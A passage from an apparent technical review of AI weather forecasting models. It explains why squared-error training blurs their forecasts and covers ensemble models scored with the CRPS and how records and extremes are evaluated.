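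Small features become unpredictable first. Two forecasts from nearly the same starting conditions soon differ on individual thunderstorms, but may agree for days on large areas of high and low pressure. Coherence therefore falls as the waves get shorter and as the *lead time*, the time between issuing the forecast and the weather it describes, gets longer. Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues explain in *On the effective resolution of deterministic AI weather models* that waves with unpredictable positions cancel out in the mean, which is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error.

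GraphCast's behaviour during training fits this account closely. Subich and colleagues tracked temperature waves about 400 km long in a coarser version of the model as it trained. After the first rounds, when the output was random, the waves' amplitude stayed close to their coherence. The network smoothed these waves early on, then partly restored them as it got better at predicting them. When training moved on to three-day forecasts, the later steps of the forecast became smoother.

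The *effective resolution* of a model is the shortest wavelength that it represents at roughly realistic strength. Subich and colleagues set the threshold at a 25% loss of power, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. By that standard, GraphCast's five-day forecasts have an effective resolution of about 1,250 km, roughly 45 times its grid spacing. A model that smooths optimally loses more than 25% of the power at wavelengths where the coherence is below 0.87, so even waves that it predicts fairly well come out too weak.

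The design of the network seems to matter much less than the loss. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) examined seven models with several different architectures, all trained on squared error. By the fifth day, all seven lacked power at wavelengths below about 800 km. Some models lose much of that power within a day. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) measured the energy of near-surface wind in one-day forecasts, at the finest scale of a 1.5° grid. Two models that give single forecasts retained 24% and 47% of that energy, while two that produce ensembles retained about 97%.

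Models trained without roll-outs also blur their forecasts. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) tested networks trained only on single steps. Each step smoothed the image a little, and the next step started from that smoothed image, so three-hour forecasts were blurrier than one-hour ones, mainly at scales below 100 km. The spectrum of a physics-based model, MPAS, barely changed over the same period.

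### How much of GraphCast's lead comes from smoothing

HRES is ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, and its equations do not blur the forecast as uncertainty grows. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Since smoothing alone lowers RMSE, they also compared the models after blurring each one's forecasts to minimize its squared error. They did this by multiplying the waves of each length by a factor, choosing the factors on forecasts from 2017 and applying them to forecasts from 2018. Blurring generally narrowed GraphCast's lead, but it still had the lower RMSE on 88.0% of the combinations.

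This is good evidence that GraphCast predicts the weather better than HRES on these measures and does not just hedge better. The test may be slightly unfair to HRES, however, because the filters blur every part of the globe equally. Details tied to mountains and coastlines are more predictable than others, and GraphCast could learn to treat them differently. Comparing GraphCast with ECMWF's ensemble average would also have given the physics-based forecasts the benefit of smoothing, but Lam and colleagues left that for later, partly because the ensemble ran at a lower resolution than HRES.

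*On the effective resolution of AI weather models* (Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2025) also finds that a low effective resolution lowers a model's squared error, especially at longer lead times. The paper proposes rescaling the waves before comparing two models, so that both forecasts are equally smooth.

In the blurring experiment, extra blurring generally lowered GraphCast's RMSE only beyond three days, the longest lead time in its roll-out training. For versions trained on fewer steps, extra blurring helped at shorter lead times. Even with that blurring, their RMSE at longer lead times was higher than the full model's, so the longer training had improved the forecasts in ways besides blurring them. A user who wants the sharpest forecasts from GraphCast could choose a version trained on fewer steps, but it would be somewhat less accurate about the large-scale weather.

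Lam and colleagues also note that short waves contribute little to the total power of the weather fields. A model can therefore lose much of its small-scale detail with little effect on its global RMSE.

### Losses that keep storms at full strength

An early attempt to prevent the smoothing was NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines a solver for the physical equations with a neural network for processes such as cloud formation. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, trained it on a mixture of penalties, whose weights they chose by experiment. One is a squared error that leaves out progressively longer waves as the lead time grows, so that the model is not penalized for putting an unpredictable small feature in the wrong place. Another compares the power at each wavenumber with that in ERA5, regardless of where the waves are.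 A third penalizes errors that remain after averaging over many forecasts.

The resulting forecasts were sharper than GraphCast's, even though NeuralGCM's grid was nearly three times coarser. They were still blurrier than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. When Kochkov and colleagues trained a small version of NeuralGCM on plain squared error instead, its RMSE improved by several percent, but its fine detail decayed during each forecast.

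NeuralGCM does not show how much a new loss can do by itself, because its physics solver should produce fine detail anyway. Subich and colleagues make this point and changed only the loss in an existing model, GraphCast. They began by rewriting the squared error at each wavenumber as two terms:

(√*P*f − √*P*o)² + 2√(*P*f *P*o)(1 − *C*)

The term on the left is zero when the forecast waves have the right strength. The one on the right penalizes waves that don't line up with the real ones, but it also contains the power of the forecast. A model can therefore reduce this penalty by weakening its waves, without placing them any better. To remove that option, Subich and colleagues replaced √(*P*f *P*o) with whichever of the two powers is larger:

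(√*P*f − √*P*o)² + 2 max(*P*f, *P*o)(1 − *C*)

Weakening the waves below their real strength now increases the left-hand term and leaves the right-hand term unchanged. Placing the waves more accurately still lowers the loss. The table shows the effect at a scale where the coherence is 0.5 and the real waves have an amplitude of 1.

| Forecast amplitude | Squared error | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
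| 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.50 |

Switching from squared error to the adjusted loss moves the best-scoring forecast from half amplitude to full amplitude. Unlike NeuralGCM's mixture, the adjusted loss has no weights or cut-off scales for the developer to choose.

Subich and colleagues took a published version of GraphCast and trained it further with this loss, first on six-hour forecasts and then on longer ones, up to three days. This took 26.2 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), whereas training a model of similar size from scratch takes about a GPU-year. They tested the result on weather from 2022. As a check, they gave GraphCast the same additional training with ordinary squared error, and its forecasts stayed blurred.

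The adjusted loss improved the effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures use different definitions. For the original forecasts, the limit is the wavelength at which they have lost a quarter of the power. The retrained forecasts are only slightly smoothed at intermediate scales, so Subich and colleagues set the limit at the wavelength below which longer forecasts have too much power, a sign of noise. A version whose training stopped after the six-hour stage was noisier, with a limit of about 450 km.

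Three and a half days ahead, the original GraphCast forecast storm Eunice, in February 2022, as too weak and too smooth. The retrained model's forecast was sharper and closer to the storm's real strength. For Hurricane Ian that September, both models placed the centre to within about 125 km five days ahead, but the original made the hurricane unrealistically weak. On average, across the tropical cyclones of June to September 2022, the two models predicted the storms' paths equally well, but the original forecast weaker storms at longer lead times. The retrained model's storms stayed about as strong as those in ECMWF's *analysis*, its estimate of the actual state of the atmosphere, although even the analysis makes cyclones weaker than they really were.

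Surface winds over North America improved in the same way. In the original GraphCast's five-day forecasts, winds from the lightest to the strongest were weaker than in ECMWF's analysis, especially in summer, while the retrained model matched the analysis. The two models differed little on temperature extremes, probably because temperature near the ground depends strongly on elevation, which both receive as an input. The wind comparison measures only how often winds of each strength occur, so a model could do well on it and still forecast strong winds on the wrong days.

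### The price in ordinary scores

Restoring the full amplitude at a scale with correlation *r* raises the expected squared error there from 1 − *r*² to 2 − 2*r*, unless the new training also improves the correlation. At *r* = 0.5, the error rises from 0.75 to 1. But the effect on the overall score should be small, because the unpredictable waves carry little of the total power. *FastNet* (2025) used the same kind of loss to fine-tune another AI weather model, and the model's RMSE was only a few percent higher than after fine-tuning on squared error.

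Subich and colleagues combined nine forecasts for the same moment, started at 12-hour intervals, into a *lagged ensemble*, following a method from *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024). They report the RMSE of the ensemble's average, not of single forecasts. The new loss hardly changed this RMSE and improved the CRPS for most variables, but rain scored worse at short lead times. Rain is patchy and never negative, so splitting it into waves makes less sense than it does for pressure or wind.

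A model can improve its CRPS without making sharper forecasts. Subich and colleagues fine-tuned another version of GraphCast on absolute error, which left it too smooth at fine scales. This version had the best CRPS in eight of their 12 headline comparisons, and the version with the adjusted loss had the best in the other four.

A developer looking only at standard scores could easily miss the difference between a sharp model and a blurred one. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) trained regional models on squared error, on a version of the adjusted loss, and on a loss based on wavelets, which are short, localized waves. Training on squared error removed a lot of fine structure from the wind and rain forecasts. The adjusted loss recovered some of it, and the wavelet loss recovered more. The models differed much less in their point-by-point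 and neighbourhood scores than in their spectra.

### Who is misled by a smooth forecast

A smooth forecast can be a correct estimate of the mean, which is what squared error rewards. Selz and colleagues conclude that an ideally trained model follows the mean of the possible outcomes over the lead times used in its training. ECMWF's ensemble average is smooth at long lead times for the same reason, and this isn't considered a fault. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, when the realistic-amplitude forecast is 2, the half-amplitude forecast is 1 and the outcomes average 1. The smoother forecast is therefore the better choice for anyone who wants the expected value.

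For GraphCast, this defence works best within the first three days. After that, blurring its forecasts further still lowers their RMSE, so they are not smooth enough to be the best estimate of the mean, but they are already too smooth to be realistic weather.

Such a map misleads people who read it as a picture of what the atmosphere will look like. Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2023), in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, studied forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which killed sixteen people in northern Europe. All the machine-learning models they tested underestimated the storm's peak winds, and none captured the sharp temperature contrast along one of its fronts. A service that used these models to issue a warning whenever the forecast wind passed a fixed threshold would issue too few.

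Calculations based on a smooth forecast can also be wrong. The power in the wind, for example, rises with the cube of its speed. If speeds of 10 and 30 metres per second are equally likely, the mean speed is 20, and 20 cubed is 8,000. The mean of the two cubes is 14,000, so using the mean speed underestimates the average power by more than 40%.

RMSE can also mislead people choosing between models. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* compared GraphCast with HRES and with Pangu-Weather, another AI model. On single forecasts, GraphCast appeared best, and its lead grew with time. With lagged ensembles, the three models were almost tied, and Pangu-Weather had the best CRPS for the large-scale pressure pattern at many lead times.

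Smoothing matters much less to someone who needs only the large-scale pattern. Air currents thousands of kilometres across steer tropical cyclones, and GraphCast predicts those currents well. Lam and colleagues found that it predicted cyclones' positions significantly more accurately than HRES at lead times from 18 hours to 4.75 days.

Users can partly correct for the smoothing. In a test on extreme heat, Lam and colleagues multiplied each forecast's departure from normal by a range of factors before checking whether it passed the threshold for the hottest 2% of cases. With both models adjusted this way, GraphCast identified extreme heat better than HRES five and ten days ahead, but not 12 hours ahead. The correction works when a forecast puts the extreme in the right place but makes it too weak, and fails when the location is uncertain. For the storm that could hit either of two cells, doubling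 the forecast of 5 mm in each gives 10 mm in both, even though the storm can hit only one.

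## Ensemble models trained or judged on whole distributions

If a storm will hit one of two cells, an ensemble can represent both possibilities without blurring them. Half of the members put 10 mm in cell A and nothing in cell B, and the other half do the reverse. Each member forecasts a storm that could happen, and the differences between members represent the uncertainty. Only the average of the members has 5 mm in both cells.

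Weather centres produce ensembles by running a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting conditions, often with small random changes to the model's calculations. ECMWF's ensemble, ENS, has 50 of these runs, called members. Some AI models now produce ensembles too, including Google DeepMind's GenCast. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) shows GenCast's forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis. The individual members were as sharp 15 days ahead as one day ahead, while their mean was somewhat blurred at one day and much more blurred at 15.

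### Why a single member scores worse than the mean

In a perfect ensemble, the real outcome *Y* behaves like one more member. Both come from the same distribution, with some mean *m* and variance *v*. If the forecast is *m*, the expected squared error is *v*. If the forecast is a single member *X*, it is

E(*X* − *Y*)² = variance of *X* + variance of *Y* = 2*v*

because the member and the outcome vary independently around *m*. A member of a perfect ensemble therefore has twice the expected squared error of the mean, and an RMSE about 41% higher. This is why the sharp forecast of the two-cell storm had twice the expected error of the even spread.

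A member of a perfect ensemble can have a larger expected error than a forecast that contains no information. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, the expected squared error was 0.75 for the smooth forecast and 1 for a forecast of the average every day. It would be 1.5 for a member of a perfect ensemble centred on the smooth forecast. Ranking single forecasts by RMSE will always put the smooth one first, however good the ensemble is.

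Forecasters usually avoid this by calculating the RMSE of the ensemble mean. They also compare that RMSE with the *spread*, the standard deviation of the members around their mean. In a large, well-calibrated ensemble the two should match on average, so the ratio of spread to RMSE, called the *spread-skill ratio*, should be close to 1. A ratio below 1 suggests overconfidence. But neither the RMSE nor the ratio alone is a score for the whole distribution. Fifty identical copies of the mean would have the same ensemble-mean RMSE as the original ensemble, and an ensemble can have the right spread around a poor forecast.

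### How the CRPS works

The CRPS compares all the members with the outcome. Let *F*(*z*) be the forecast probability that the value will be at most *z*, and let 1{*y* ≤ *z*} be 1 if the outcome *y* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. Then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for one threshold, such as whether at most 5 mm of rain will fall. For an ensemble with members *x*₁ to *x*_M, the same number comes from distances:

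CRPS = (1/*M*) Σ|*x*ⱼ − *y*| − (1/2*M*²) ΣΣ|*x*ⱼ − *x*ₖ|

The first term is the average distance from a member to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two members, counting every pair in both orders and each member with itself. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same unit as the forecast.

Suppose four members predict 2, 4, 6 and 12 mm of rain, and 6 mm falls. Their distances from the outcome are 4, 2, 0 and 6 mm, which average 3 mm. The average distance between members, counting each member paired with itself, is 4 mm. The CRPS is the first average minus half the second, or 3 − 2 = 1 mm. The threshold form gives the same answer. The forecast probability of rainfall at or below the threshold is 1/4 between 2 and 4 mm and 1/2 between 4 and 6 mm, when both should be 0, and 3/4 between 6 and 12 mm, when it should be 1. Squaring each error, multiplying by the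 width of its interval and adding the results gives 2/16 + 2/4 + 6/16 = 1 mm.

We can compare this ensemble with one whose members all forecast the mean of 6 mm, assuming the first ensemble is right and the four amounts are equally likely.

| Rain that falls | CRPS, members at 2, 4, 6 and 12 mm | CRPS, all members at 6 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 2 | 4 |
| 4 mm | 1 | 2 |
| 6 mm | 1 | 0 |
| 12 mm | 4 | 6 |
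| Average | 2 | 3 |

The collapsed ensemble scores better on the day when 6 mm falls, but its average score is 50% worse. When all members agree, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. When they differ, the second term subtracts half their average separation from the score. Spreading them too far worsens the score, because their average distance from the outcome grows by more than the amount subtracted.

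The CRPS formula gives small ensembles too little credit for spread because it includes each member's zero distance to itself in the average. With only two members, the credit is half what it should be. The *fair* CRPS leaves out those zeros by dividing by 2*M*(*M* − 1) instead of 2*M*². The correction matters in training, when developers often generate just two members at a time to save computing power.

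### GenCast: an ensemble made from noise

GenCast is a *diffusion model*, the kind behind many image generators. For each 12-hour step, it starts with a map of random noise and refines it 20 times into a weather map, guided by the two previous weather states. Repeating this with different noise produces the different members of the ensemble.

The developers trained GenCast's neural network on squared error, the same kind of loss that blurs GraphCast. They added noise to maps from ERA5 and trained the network to recover the originals. When there is a lot of noise, many originals are possible, and the network's output is a blurred mean of them. But each refinement moves the map only part of the way towards that output. Fewer weather maps are then consistent with the partly finished one, and by the end their mean is a single sharp map.

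Price and colleagues compared 50-member forecasts from GenCast and ENS for 2019. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. The largest gains, of 10–30%, were mostly in the first three to five days. At lead times of one to four days, GenCast's average cyclone track had about the same position error as ENS's at a lead time 12 hours shorter.

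To find out how much the diffusion method contributed, the team built an ordinary single-forecast model with the same architecture and ran it from many slightly altered starting states. This ensemble, GenCast-Perturbed, had blurred members and was consistently overconfident. GenCast had a better CRPS on 99% of the combinations. Making an ensemble from a model that predicts the mean therefore isn't enough, because every member is still smooth.

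### Two models trained on the CRPS

ECMWF used the CRPS more directly, as the training loss. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of ECMWF's AI weather model, AIFS, that receives fresh random numbers at every point of its internal grid at each six-hour step. During training, the program runs two or four members from the same starting state and compares them with the one outcome in ERA5. Identical members would lose the credit for spread, so the network learns to turn the random numbers into plausible differences between members.

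If an ensemble has two members and one matches the outcome exactly, the other can take any value without changing the fair CRPS. Lang and colleagues closed this loophole by using a mixture of 95% fair CRPS and 5% ordinary CRPS.

Changing the loss prevented blurring. AIFS trained on squared error lost small-scale detail as the forecast went on, while members of AIFS-CRPS, which has a similar design, kept a realistic amount for the full 15 days. Lang and colleagues then compared 50-member AIFS-CRPS forecasts, on a grid of about 30 km, with ENS forecasts on a 9 km grid, from February to September 2024. AIFS-CRPS scored 5–20% better than ENS for most variables above the surface, but it was often worse in the stratosphere, which counted for little in its training loss. Its rain forecasts were better for about eight days and worse towards the end of the 15 days.

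Google DeepMind's later model, FGN, also learns from the CRPS. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) vary its forecasts in two ways. To represent uncertainty about the model itself, they trained four networks separately and took 14 ensemble members from each. Within each network, they also use 32 new random numbers at every step to adjust the calculations in the same way across the globe. FGN skips GenCast's repeated refinements, so it produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster, in just under a minute.

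In tests on 2023, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of combinations, by 6.5% on average. Its average cyclone tracks had a further advantage of about 24 hours over GenCast's at lead times of three to five and a half days. Part of that advantage arose because the software that locates cyclones works better with FGN's six-hour steps than with GenCast's 12-hour ones. A version of FGN with 12-hour steps was still more accurate than GenCast at lead times of two days or more.

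These models' lead over physics-based forecasts depends on whether those forecasts have had their usual statistical corrections. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN's operational version, WeatherNext 2, and the operational GenCast on temperatures over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% better than raw ENS's, and GenCast's was 17% better. A simple correction, fitted to earlier ENS forecasts, improved ENS by 14%, which left WeatherNext 2 about 13% better than corrected ENS and GenCast only 3–4% better.

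Much of GenCast's lead over raw ENS on this variable thus came from errors in ENS that are fairly easy to correct. One was overconfidence, with a spread-skill ratio of only 0.65–0.7 at short lead times, rising to about 0.88 after five days. Corrections might also improve the AI forecasts, but Wessel and colleagues did not apply any to them. Their comparison covers a single variable in a single year, and ECMWF has since given ENS a finer grid.

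### Daily use in 2026

ECMWF (2025) put the AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation alongside its physics-based forecasts on 1 July 2025. A second version followed on 12 May 2026, which ECMWF says also forecasts ocean waves and produces tropical cyclone tracks. ECMWF (2026) has tentatively scheduled a third version for the last quarter of 2026.

The AI ensemble still depends on ECMWF's physics-based system for its starting conditions. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when an upgrade changed those conditions in 2026, errors in the first version's forecasts of temperature near the ground grew by as much as 20%. ECMWF had to train the new version on data from the upgraded system and introduce the new version and the upgrade on the same day.

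WeatherNext 2 has 64 ensemble members. Google worked with the US National Hurricane Center, the UK Met Office and CIRA, an American research institute, to extend it to tropical cyclone forecasting. The model also supplies forecasts for Google Search and Maps (Çelebi, *Google launches WeatherNext 2 with FGN architecture*, 2025), but Google labels the public forecast data experimental. GenCast, renamed WeatherNext Gen, remains available for research and comparisons.

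### Whether each map hangs together

Developers normally calculate the CRPS separately for each grid cell and then average the results. This can give a perfect score to an ensemble that includes impossible maps. In the two-cell example, a second ensemble might give each cell an independent 50% chance of 10 mm. A quarter of its members would have storms in both cells and a quarter would have none, although exactly one of the cells is certain to have a storm.

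| Ensemble | CRPS in each cell | CRPS of total rain |
|---|---|---|
| One storm, in A or B | 2.5 mm | 0 mm |
| Each cell decided independently | 2.5 mm | 1.25 mm |

The two ensembles get the same score in each cell and differ only in the total, which matters if both cells drain into the same river. The second ensemble gives a 25% chance of a 20 mm total, which cannot happen.

Alet and colleagues acknowledge this problem, since FGN's training loss scores each place and variable separately. They suggest that FGN's design avoids it. Each forecast step has about 87 million values but only 32 random numbers to vary them, so the network cannot make each cell vary independently. The easiest way to score well everywhere may then be to learn how the weather in different places varies together. They present this as speculation and say that it does not guarantee realistic maps.

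They tested the maps by calculating the CRPS for averages and maximums over circular areas from 120 km to 3,828 km across. FGN improved on GenCast by 8.7% for averages and 7.5% for maximums, so it had learned something about how neighbouring places are related. It also did better than GenCast on wind speed, which depends on getting the east-west and north-south winds right together.

The same test showed a weakness in GenCast-Perturbed. For individual cells, its CRPS was better than or close to that of ENS on 82% of combinations, despite its blurred members. The share was 86% for area averages but fell to 50% for area maximums, which depend more on sharp local peaks. GenCast was better than ENS on about 98% of combinations for both area averages and area maximums.

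Another option is the *energy score*, a version of the CRPS that measures distances between whole maps instead of single values. In the example above, the score is 3.5 for the ensemble with one storm and 4.3 for the other ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that both Google models also had better energy scores than ENS for temperature.

Good area scores still leave some faults undetected. FGN's maps sometimes contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the mesh inside the network, mainly in humidity at high altitudes. During development, one of its networks produced unstable forecasts, which the team discovered by looking at the power at each wavelength. An early version of AIFS-CRPS produced too much fine detail, the opposite of GraphCast's fault, and the excess spread to larger scales as the forecast went on. Lang and colleagues reduced this by removing the fine detail from each state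 before adding the predicted change. The 2026 version of AIFS ENS instead uses a loss that scores several spatial scales. Clare and colleagues say that this and other changes have reduced the artefacts.

### Does the CRPS favour overconfidence?

A proper score is best when the forecast matches the true distribution, but real forecasts are always somewhat wrong, and the score may penalize opposite errors unequally. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) that the CRPS penalizes a forecast more for being too wide by some factor than for being too narrow by the same factor. The table shows the effect when the outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast has the right mean.

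| Forecast standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Increase in CRPS over a perfect forecast | Increase in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 0.046 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.564 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.092 | 0.32 |

Doubling the spread worsens the CRPS twice as much as halving it does. The logarithmic score penalizes halving more, because it heavily penalizes outcomes far outside a narrow forecast. Buchweitz and colleagues found that the choice of score changed how forecasters ranked on real COVID-19 death forecasts. Among ten leading forecasters, the four with the widest distributions ranked an average of two places higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS. The four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under the CRPS.

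This is a good reason to check the calibration of any model trained or chosen by CRPS, but the weather models tested so far show little sign of the problem. FGN's spread-skill ratio was close to 1 at all lead times. Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 was well calibrated for temperature, whether it was confident or uncertain, and that its probabilities for extreme heat were reliable. The asymmetry affects the choice between imperfect forecasts, and a flexible network may get close enough to the right spread that the asymmetry makes little difference.

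AIFS-CRPS had too much spread outside the tropics for several variables. Lang and colleagues think the likely cause is its starting conditions, which ECMWF had varied more widely to make up for the lack of spread in ENS. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether training on the CRPS makes a network overconfident.

### Rare storms in an average CRPS

Like the Brier score, an average CRPS gives rare events little weight. Suppose one day in 500 has an even chance of a 50 mm cloudburst or no rain. A model that forecasts these odds correctly, with half its members at 0 mm and half at 50 mm, has a CRPS of 12.5 mm that day. A model whose members are all dry has an expected CRPS of 25 mm. Averaged over 500 days, the difference is only 0.025 mm.

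If both models have a CRPS of about 1 mm on ordinary days, the second could make up for missing every cloudburst by improving its ordinary forecasts by 2.5%. FGN improved on GenCast by an average of 6.5%, so a gain of that size could hide such a failure. The *threshold-weighted* CRPS, which Loveday and Hertneky used for extreme rain, removes most of the influence of ordinary days.

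## Record-breaking heat, cold and wind: a test on the extremes alone

Leaving ordinary days out of the score is a simpler way to stop them from hiding failures. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) did this to compare three AI models that give single forecasts (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with the physics-based HRES. Earlier tests often counted about the top 5% of cases as extreme, a threshold that includes many fairly moderate events. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how the AI models handle weather more extreme than anything in their training data.

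### What counts as a record

For each grid cell and calendar month, the researchers found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the period used to train nearly all the models. Any more extreme value in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. For example, if the highest July temperature in a cell was 38 °C, every July temperature above 38 °C there in 2020 was a heat record. These thresholds stayed the same even after a record was broken, because the models were not updated after training. A single heatwave could therefore produce many records, in neighbouring cells and on successive days.

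The test covered 244,450 land grid cells outside Antarctica, twice a day. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records outnumbered cold records by about five to one, as expected in a warming climate. But they made up only about one in 1,100 of the year's temperature values. If a model's squared error on heat records were four times its usual size, its MSE for the year would rise by less than 0.3%.

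### The ranking reverses

On all the 2020 data, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. All three beat HRES on wind at nearly all lead times. On the records alone, HRES had a lower RMSE than every AI model for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after day five. The 2018 results followed the same pattern. Replacing calendar months with a moving 31-day window reduced the number of heat records to 90,471 but left the ranking unchanged.

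Averaged over the whole year, all the models had small biases. For record-breaking events, the AI models forecast too little heat, cold and wind, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records, but much less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues say the AI models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. They conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

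Zhang and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of scoring the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis. They then scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against ECMWF's analysis, and HRES again scored better. But that analysis contained 338,235 wind records for 2020, more than six times as many as ERA5, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its finer grid may be the reason. If so, many of these records reflect finer detail in the data more than unusual weather, and HRES would have an advantage in forecasting them because it runs on the same fine grid.

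### Missed records and false alarms

The AI models also forecast fewer records than ERA5 contained. HRES forecast about as many as ECMWF's analysis contained, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times. A model can forecast the right number of records but on the wrong dates, so Zhang and colleagues calculated *precision*, the share of forecast records that occurred, and *recall*, the share of actual records that the model forecast.

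A forecaster can usually raise recall by warning more often, but this lowers precision somewhat. To compare the models fairly, Zhang and colleagues shifted all of each model's forecasts up or down in steps, by up to 1.5 times their usual variation at each place, and recalculated precision and recall at each step. For all three kinds of record, and at every lead time, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall. It also beat Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Lam and colleagues had found that GraphCast did better than HRES on the hottest 2% of cases at longer lead times, so the ranking seems to depend on how extreme the event is.

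### The forecaster's dilemma

Choosing cases by their outcome can favour bad forecasters. Suppose a town's record high is 40 °C, and on some summer days there is a 10% chance of 42 °C and a 90% chance of 36 °C. An honest forecaster gives the mean, 36.6 °C, and a 10% chance of a record. An alarmist always forecasts 42 °C and a 100% chance of a record.

| Forecaster | Squared error, all days | Squared error, record days | Brier score, all days | Brier score, record days |
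|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.24 | 29.16 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Alarmist | 32.4 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

The alarmist's scores are ten times worse over all days but perfect on record days alone. The Brier score is proper when it covers every day, but not when it covers only record days. A record occurred on every one of those days, so a forecaster scores best by always reporting 100%, whatever the true probability was.

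Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. They cite a general result about multiplying a proper score by a weight *w*(*y*) that depends on the outcome *y*. If the true probability density is *g*(*y*), the forecast with the best expected score is proportional to *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*) instead of *g*(*y*). With a weight of 1 above the record and 0 below it, forecasters score best on average by forecasting as if a record were certain.

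In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, one forecaster always predicts the true mean of each outcome, and an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. Over all outcomes, their mean squared errors are 0.67 and 6.96. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors are 2.12 and 1.61, so the extremist scores better. This reversal disappears when the outcomes are predictable enough. Lerch and colleagues see the same problem in public life, where people tend to judge forecasters only after a disaster. An Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in 2012 over the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people, and the country's supreme court acquitted them three years later.

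HRES does not exaggerate extremes, since it forecasts about the right number of records and its RMSE over all days is similar to that of the AI models. But selecting days by their outcome also penalizes forecasts of the mean, even very good ones. The table compares two forecasts. The first has realistic amplitude and a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome. The second is the first multiplied by 0.9, which makes it smoother and the best estimate of the mean. The table assumes normal distributions and measures everything in standard deviations of the weather.

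| Forecast | Squared error, all days | Bias when the outcome is 3 | Squared error when the outcome is 3 | Bias when the outcome is 4 | Squared error when the outcome is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.19 | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.76 | 0.73 |
| Realistic amplitude | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.28 | −0.40 | 0.35 |

The smooth forecast scores better over all days but worse on the extremes, and its bias grows linearly with the size of the extreme. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, but here it has nothing to do with training data, because both forecasts contain the same information and neither has a cap. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) object to the study on these grounds in *Beyond the record*. Even an ideal forecast of the mean should have a growing bias on records, so this bias can't show that a model is unable to extrapolate.

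### Selecting cases by the forecast

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma, so they added a second test using only the cases in which HRES and the operational GraphCast had both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had the lower error, though on a much smaller set of cases.

Selecting days by their forecast is normally safe. If a forecaster gives the true mean, days forecast at 42 °C should average 42 °C. The alarmist fails this check, because the days it forecasts at 42 °C average 36.6 °C. Smoothing should be an advantage here, because the smooth forecast is the better estimate of the mean. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, when the realistic forecast is 3, the expected squared error is 0.28 for the realistic forecast and 0.19 for the smooth one. If HRES and GraphCast differed only in smoothness, GraphCast should have scored better on the second test.

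This is a fairly good answer to the charge that HRES won by exaggerating, but the test drops every record that either model failed to forecast, so it cannot measure missed records. It also drops the false alarms that HRES raised alone. In the town example, the honest forecaster never forecasts above 40 °C, so no cases would be left to compare.

Requiring both models to agree also brings back some of the original problem. HRES has information that GraphCast lacks, so when HRES also forecasts a record, the outcome will tend to be more extreme than GraphCast's forecast, even if GraphCast is right on average over all its own record forecasts. The same applies to HRES when GraphCast also forecasts a record, and it is hard to say which model this hurts more.

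The precision and recall results are a stronger reply because they include every missed record and every false alarm, and because raising all of a model's forecasts together should undo much of the effect of smoothing. HRES still came out ahead. The main weakness is that each model was scored against its own reference data. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing only the reference data can flip the rankings on temperature records.

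### Two explanations for weak forecasts of records

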